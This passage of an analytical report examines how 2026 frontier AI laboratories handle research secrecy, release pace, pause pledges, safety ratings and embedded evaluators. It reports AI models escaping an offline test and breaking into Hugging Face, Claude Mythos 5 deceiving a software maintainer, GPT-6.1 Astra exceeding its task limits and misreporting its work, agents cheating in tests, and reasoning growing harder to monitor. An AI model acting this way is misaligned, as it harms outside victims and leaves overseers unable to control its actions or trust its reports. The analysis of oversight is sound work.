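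Anthropic's four papers on cryptography, published on 30 November, are a better test, because at least one of them could be dangerous. An internal Claude model had found a new way for quantum computers to attack some of the mathematics meant to protect data from them. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack did not break the American standards but expected it to improve. A simple rule of withholding dangerous findings would have kept the paper on this attack private, but publishing was probably safer, because the people who maintain encryption systems need to know about a weakness years before anyone can exploit it.

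### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kept private | Published | Motive that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model, for nine months | Design and smaller models | Safety |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Design, data and training method | System card with harmful answers | Mainly commercial |
| Anthropic's research, since 2023 | Capability research, data and costs | Safety results, including bad ones about Claude | Safety for research, commercial for data and costs |
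| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Code, for six months | Paper on the model | Commercial |
| Google DeepMind's rules, 2025 | Strategic and unflattering papers | Hundreds of other papers | Commercial |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Technical report | Weights | Commercial |
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Reportedly, findings on economic harm | Other economic studies | Commercial |
| Pretraining loss, 2026 | Methods behind the improvement | Losses | Neither fits fully |
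| AI-written proofs, 2026 | Training of the models | Complete proofs | Either |

GPT-2 is the only case in which a laboratory clearly withheld something for safety and had little commercial reason to do so. It is also the oldest case, from before OpenAI had a product. In the later cases, the safety motive is more evident in what Anthropic and OpenAI published, such as the blackmail study and the GPT-4 system card, than in what they withheld.

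The table probably understates how much research is withheld for safety. A researcher whose paper is blocked because it makes Gemini look bad may complain to a newspaper, but few people would complain that their employer had refused to publish instructions for making a virus. Laboratories may therefore hold many such findings that outsiders never hear of. But these would not explain why Google delayed papers for exactly six months, or why almost nobody will say how much a model cost to build.

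## Whether working faster makes laboratories less careful

Laboratories announce their release dates even when they keep development costs secret, so outsiders know more about a laboratory's pace than about most of its habits. But pace can mean the time between releases, the time from an idea to a product, or the hours people work, and these often don't match. Most of DeepSeek's staff go home by seven, yet they compete with engineers who work weekends. A laboratory that releases a model every two months may have tested each one for six months, because it can work on several at once.

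Exhausted people make more mistakes, and a rushed launch leaves testers little time to find faults. A laboratory can release often without either problem, but releases are easier to count than exhausted staff or rushed launches.

### Release dates in 2026

The table counts new versions of each company's most capable model line and leaves out smaller and specialised models.

| Laboratory | Major releases in 2026 | Median interval |
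|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (early September), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | About 65 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 69 days |
| Google DeepMind | Four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November, including Carbon (28 October) and Neon (18 November) | Two to three weeks, autumn only |
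| xAI | Grok 4.5 (early July) | Too few dated releases |

Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI more than any of its competitors, yet it released flagship models about as often as OpenAI. The median time between releases differed by four days, but with only five intervals for one company and four for the other, that difference is not meaningful.

Google's figure covers a single burst of releases. Artificial Analysis noted in November that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, but in August the company's previous flagship was months behind schedule. A median for the whole year would probably be much longer. Grok 4.5 came out in a week of many releases, as the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) suggests.

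All these counts depend on what companies choose to call a model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together. The first Fable and Mythos models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were one underlying model with different safeguards, so counting names would have given two releases instead of one. Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026), a timeline of official announcements, has five entries in under four weeks for versions of one Qwen image model. The timeline lists no Gemini 4 model up to 13 October, although Google's seven weeks began around the end of September.

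Including smaller and restricted models changes the results a great deal. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restricted Mythos Preview and the three Claude 5.5 models lowers Anthropic's median from 69 days to about 17. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol lowers OpenAI's to about seven weeks. Anthropic then looks much faster than OpenAI.

Release dates can be ambiguous too. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch, and limited the preview at the US government's request so that officials could assess the model. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Some of the gaps in the table therefore reflect US government decisions.

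### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk defends xAI's way of working by arguing that a late entrant can catch up only by building faster than everyone else. Small teams have fewer meetings and handovers, and the person who makes a decision usually has to carry it out. In July 2025 he abolished the job title of researcher at xAI and said the company had only engineers. Staff work long hours and have slept at the office before deadlines.

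xAI's best evidence is its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which it brought into service in 122 days in 2024. Projects of that size usually take years. But xAI also ran gas turbines there without air permits, on the grounds that they were temporary, and local residents and environmental groups objected strongly. The benefit of speed went to the company while other people breathed the exhaust.

xAI's record on models is similar. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks after xAI changed its instructions, and a day or so later the company launched Grok 4 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI issued a card the following month. Working fast has not put xAI in the lead either, and the company has since lost all of Musk's co-founders and become part of SpaceX. Bad management could explain its troubles as easily as long hours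 could, so xAI is a poor test of the effects of either.

Safe Superintelligence took the opposite commercial approach. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before then. The founders argued that this would protect both safety and research from short-term commercial pressure. A company without customers has no launch date to meet and can abandon a bad idea without letting customers down.

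The company rejected product deadlines, but it never offered to hold back its research. In its founding announcement, it promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. Safe Superintelligence still had no product at the end of 2025, so it had no customers whose complaints could reveal a model's faults. It had also published almost nothing that outsiders could use to judge how careful it was.

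### How far AI speeds up the work

Laboratories can now work faster without longer hours because AI writes much of their code. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, thinks that in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI published *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), which reported that more than 92% of the company's technical staff used Codex, and that engineers who used it merged about 70% more code changes. Nicholson works for OpenAI and was describing an event to promote the product. It is also unclear whom these engineers were compared with. If it was colleagues who didn't use Codex, they made up fewer than 8% of technical staff and may do quite different work. If it was the same engineers at an earlier date, other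 things had changed as well.

Writing code faster does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers must still choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project takes 73% as long as before, a gain in speed of about 37%.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR, the evaluator, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust estimates based on how productive people feel.

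Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

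Less than two months later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. His remark doesn't strictly contradict the October finding. AI could have contributed a lot to the newest models without raising the long-run rate, and Google had released several models between the finding and the remark. But the finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it included measurements and he was speaking in an interview about a successful run of launches.

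OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss suggest an acceleration in 2026, but do not show how much of it came from AI rather than from more chips or better ideas.

A large speed-up could affect how careful a laboratory is even if everyone worked normal hours. According to Nicholson, Codex reviews every code change at OpenAI, so AI checks work that AI increasingly writes. This review may catch bugs that a tired person would miss, but it is less reassuring if the reviewer and the author tend to miss the same errors, or if an agent has a reason to hide what it did.

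### OpenAI's schedule and the July breach

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation helps with known dangers, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

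In August 2026, WIRED published OpenAI staff's accounts of pressure to ship. Staff who complain to reporters may not be typical, and most software companies have pressure to ship. The Hugging Face breach provides more specific evidence, because people had warned about the danger beforehand.

In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped in July from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days.

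OpenAI had missed chances to prevent the breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. In the weeks between that discovery and the news of the breach, it released GPT-5.6 to the public. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times summary with more detail on the two employees whose warning executives set aside to keep to the release schedule. The employees had written that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and said that no new security measures followed.

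This is the best evidence that working faster made a frontier laboratory less careful, because it connects a specific safeguard that staff had asked for to a specific deadline. OpenAI knew about the problem and could have paused the tests.

Speed is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses training and evaluation that had encouraged misbehaviour, hard tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop, and the extent to which OpenAI's safeguards covered internal tests. A slower company could have made all these mistakes. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to fix them, which is uncertain given French-Owen's account of boring problems being neglected.

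### A similar failure without a launch date

In another test that July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off. It sells no models, so pressure to launch a product cannot explain that decision. Both July incidents began when people tested a capable model without closing off its access to real systems. Testers can make that mistake because of commercial haste, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, or because they don't foresee what the model will try.

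Anthropic's own pace may also have mattered, though less directly. It had launched Mythos 5 only in June, twelve days after Opus 4.8, and longer testing might have revealed the tendency to deceive. There is no public evidence either way.

### Decisions to wait

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex the next month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and one of whether it reported truthfully what it had done. The two faults are dangerous together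 because a model that exceeds its authority and conceals it is hard to correct.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the model was meant to be a major improvement at working without human help, which is what OpenAI's business customers pay for. OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", and that pace probably made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November, so the company's flagship was two to six weeks late. A laboratory with one big release a year would have much more to lose by cancelling it. OpenAI also still released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September.

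Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same executives could have chosen differently, and outsiders would then not have learned of the bad test results.

Anthropic put off training its latest model for at least six weeks, and a delay before training wastes less work than one after it has begun. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, which was a bad time to give new shareholders such news (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is about three-fifths of Anthropic's usual interval between flagship releases. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving model capabilities to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026,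 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The staff move may matter more than the delay, because those people will presumably still be doing the new work after January.

Anthropic added a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. OpenAI called for a slower pace the same day but gave no specifics, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

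Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case the waiting periods would total twelve weeks. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a first small step, so the criticism applies better to the rule's effect than to its purpose.

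How much a delay of a few weeks helps depends on what makes AI unsafe. If most failures come from poor execution, time to improve security and finish alignment work is very useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the belief that execution is the main problem the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If nobody yet knows how to align superintelligent AI, six weeks will barely help. Lifland takes this second view, and adds that America's lead over China is far too short to cover the slowdown he wants.

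The July incidents fit the first view fairly well, since better monitoring and a properly closed network would have prevented most of the damage. GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, because OpenAI's researchers knew how they wanted the model to behave but trained a more capable one that behaved worse.

### Why counting incidents does not settle it

It is tempting to compare laboratories by their number of known incidents. But the number that the public hears about is roughly the product of four quantities:

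published incidents = test runs × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose two laboratories each carry out 10,000 long test runs. In the first, agents misbehave seriously in 10 runs, staff notice nine of these, and the company discloses all nine. In the second, agents misbehave seriously in 50 runs, but staff notice only ten of these and the company discloses three. The second laboratory would look three times as safe to the public, even though its agents misbehaved five times as often.

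It can be hard to know what share of incidents a laboratory notices. OpenAI's staff missed the Hugging Face attack for days and kept finding more unauthorised activity for months. Such activity may also be getting harder to notice. Korbak and colleagues mention that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Korbak had worked on finding out why. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that the models had improved or that their overseers could see less.

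Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who outside the company knows about it. Hugging Face was an outside victim and could have disclosed the incident even if OpenAI had not. A public body ran the test of Mythos 5, so Anthropic did not control whether the results came out either. When a model misbehaves on its developer's own computers, no one outside the company sees it. The lack of a comparable public incident at Google DeepMind or xAI is therefore very weak evidence that they are more careful.

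Independent tests under the same conditions are more informative. AI Forecast Ledger quotes another TechCrunch report, from 1 December, that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than rivals' agents in new tests of this kind. So the two companies with the best-known incidents of the summer had some of the best-behaved models. But such tests measure the models, and the July failures were also failures by the people running those models.

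To learn whether speed itself makes a laboratory careless, researchers would need records that companies rarely publish. They could begin with the number of days between the end of a model's training and its launch, and the hours of testing done in that time. They would also need the total number of agent runs, including those with safeguards off, and reports of near misses as well as actual harm. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses from pilots partly because accidents are too rare to learn from on their own.

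Comparisons within one laboratory would be the most useful, because they hold much of its culture constant. If the models that OpenAI launched after short tests had more serious faults than the ones it tested for longer, after adjusting for capability, that would be good evidence against haste. Researchers would also have to include unreleased models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, or they would miss a case in which the tests found faults and the company held the model back.

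## Whether stated attitudes to risk match conduct

Companies publish few records of how carefully they test their models, but their leaders often talk publicly about danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI by mid-July 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as writing in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. It would be hard to tell the three laboratories apart by statements like these.

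### What leaders and staff say

The leaders disagreed more openly in November over how much people should eventually let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that if statistics show self-driving cars crash less often than people do, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Neither Meta's Alexandr Wang nor Altman named Anthropic, but Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

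Amodei said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people should often stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it should be free to do many tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

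The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction covers most of them, because they were about tasks, but it doesn't easily cover a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The passage imagines AI systems distributing an economy's resources, though he offered this only as one possible future. His complaint about his rivals is fair, because OpenAI also sells agents that work unattended, and nobody in the dispute named a safeguard that one company has and the others lack. Some AI leaders worried that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash, so they had a reason to defend human control whatever they believed.

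Surveys of staff depend less on a few spokespeople. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, questioned in August. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so probably well under half answered.

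People can expect rapid AI progress without fearing it. Someone might expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery, which most people would welcome, without worrying that anybody will lose control of the system. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, but thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies will keep it for themselves. Sacher and colleagues did ask about one bad outcome, unemployment. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and the public. The two groups seem to differ mainly in how fast they think AI will improve.

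*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said anybody who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

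One participant thought that working at a frontier laboratory had changed what people believe, having watched models improve for years while the arguments against further progress kept failing. Others said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the laboratories, and sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. The researchers invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal connections and recommendations, and people who already worry about self-improving AI are more likely to give up an hour to talk about it. Seven employees are also too few to compare one company with another.

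### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute tries to grade what companies do about risk. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a survey they sent to each company. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparation for AI that could match or exceed people and escape their control.

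Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted these to numbers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. It averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
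| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute appears to round grades down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. One passage in the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the C on the scorecard matches how it graded the other labs.

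Anthropic got a B in governance and OpenAI a C. This gap is the largest single source of the 0.38 difference between their overall scores, but accounts for less than half of it. Anthropic also did better on current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. The two companies got the same grade in existential safety, and reviewers found that none of the top three companies had an explicit strategy for it. Anthropic's higher overall score is therefore little evidence of which company is better prepared for the danger that both talk about most.

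Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also small compared with the likely disagreement among reviewers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. But if four reviewers graded each domain and one of them had marked Anthropic a full letter lower throughout, its overall score would have fallen by 0.25, about two-thirds of its lead. A different panel could easily have put OpenAI first, though no plausible panel would have closed the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral.

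The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering helped them because it counts as an indicator and gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four. This advantage could easily have decided fifth place, where Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. It is less likely to explain the grades at the bottom, since a company with little to report also has little reason to answer, and DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a safety framework.

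Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, also co-wrote the interview study. Another, Stuart Russell, said in the summary the institute published with the grades that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute even gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that it organised. A company trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign that statement, because it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

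These views probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking. Mistral disagrees, and told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safeguards. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training. But it doesn't excuse Mistral for failing to publish the safety framework it promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

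A bigger problem with the index is that the institute cannot check what companies tell it. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on practices it can document. The evidence stops a month before the July incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, so the grades do not reflect either one.

### Safety culture on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed only companies' written promises. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The median was 18%, but a company that copied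 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

On this measure, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI almost disappears, and Meta moves slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Google's framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy and predate an important change in February 2026.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The chip maker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Neither measure shows much about how employees would behave if a safety test threatened a launch.

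xAI also scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, and then launched Grok 4 without a system card. The draft of its framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking limits, and the final framework that xAI published the next month no longer contained them.

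Anthropic and G42 scored highest on speaking up, at 90%. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect those who used it.

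Anthropic's conduct has so far been consistent with its promise. Coxon and Zarkesh criticised the company openly after they resigned, and several of Coxon's colleagues supported him while they still worked there. At Meta, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers in October is harder to judge, but a firm written promise not to retaliate might at least have reassured their colleagues.

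### OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike. It gave them four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. By June 2025, at least ten people, including Leike, had left the largest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

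According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. The pledge was vague enough to make it difficult to judge whether this was a breach. By OpenAI's later figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If OpenAI meant to give the team a fifth of its 2023 capacity continuously, that would have been about 7% of its 2024 capacity, several times what the team reportedly got. But if the fifth was a total to be used evenly over four years, the team was due only 5% of 2023 capacity each year, or a little under 2% of 2024 capacity.

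On the most generous reading, OpenAI may have come close to keeping its promise as literally worded, but few people who read the announcement would have understood it that way. This reading also does not explain the old hardware, or why OpenAI dissolved a four-year project after ten months.

OpenAI's public language moved in the other direction. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website and found that "safe" and related words appeared 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. These are raw totals, so OpenAI may simply have published more text. It also kept doing other safety work, as French-Owen saw. Still, a reader judging OpenAI's commitment to safety by its website would have thought it was growing in 2024, the year the company disbanded its superalignment team.

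Scores that rely on a company's own disclosures can mislead in the same way. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, mostly in 2023, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83%, compared with an average of 53%. The superalignment pledge was not among the promises, and the method would have had trouble catching a breach of it, since OpenAI was unlikely to publish how little computing power the team received.

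### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because the company had promised the most. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, removed the commitment to stop on its own. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

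Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It uses the same argument to justify building leading models at all. The argument is plausible for a single company, but every other company can make it too, and then nobody stops. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind's newer framework also lets the company weigh its risks against those that competitors already pose, and OpenAI's lets it adjust its requirements if a rival proceeds without similar safeguards.

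The old commitment was weaker than its reputation, however. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built equally dangerous models without them, and Stelling and colleagues gave the commitment's rules on halting development only 50%. They also credit Anthropic with explaining the 2026 change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had defined a dangerous speed-up in AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

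Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI halted a large training run in August, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay the start of its next one by at least six weeks. In this respect their conduct has been better than their promises. But outsiders can tell whether a company has broken a commitment to a definite threshold, while executives can end a voluntary delay whenever they like or decide against one next time.

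Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction and lost the contract, which is strong evidence that it meant what it said about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised its military work. When interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic would have difficulty enforcing its limits if it doesn't know how a customer used its model.

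### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators could check some of these claims. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

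OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask the groups to delay publication.

This is a real improvement. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, no company had committed to letting outsiders publish their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute had also found that OpenAI finished external testing of a model only after employees had been using it widely for some time. Evaluators already on site could start much earlier.

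The limits on publication matter most when the findings are bad. Redactions can protect the public by hiding how to build a weapon, but a company could also protect itself by redacting how often a model deceived its testers, and readers could not easily tell the difference. A delay of a few weeks could also hold back a damaging report until after a launch. At OpenAI, evaluators may have no right to follow a problem into parts of the company outside the agreed scope. And unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators work at the companies' invitation. The arrangements will be much more convincing once an evaluator has published something that the company clearly wanted to keep quiet and has kept its access.

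### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited a commitment to pause that the company had dropped in February. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

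Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, four months after his institute ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are consistent because the highest grade was a C+, which the institute considers far below an adequate standard. The statement judges Anthropic against what safety requires, while much of the company's own defence compares it with its competitors.

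The charge that Anthropic is racing is largely accurate. In the same week that Amodei said society might need limits on AI's ability to build more powerful AI, The Straits Times reported that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends the company's record.

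The 14-day waiting period he announced in the essay does limit the use of AI to build better AI, the activity critics object to most, but only by delaying it. Anthropic would lose more of its lead in a longer wait, so the length of the next waiting period will be better evidence of how seriously the company takes its own warnings.

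## Whether researchers who change laboratories spread their culture

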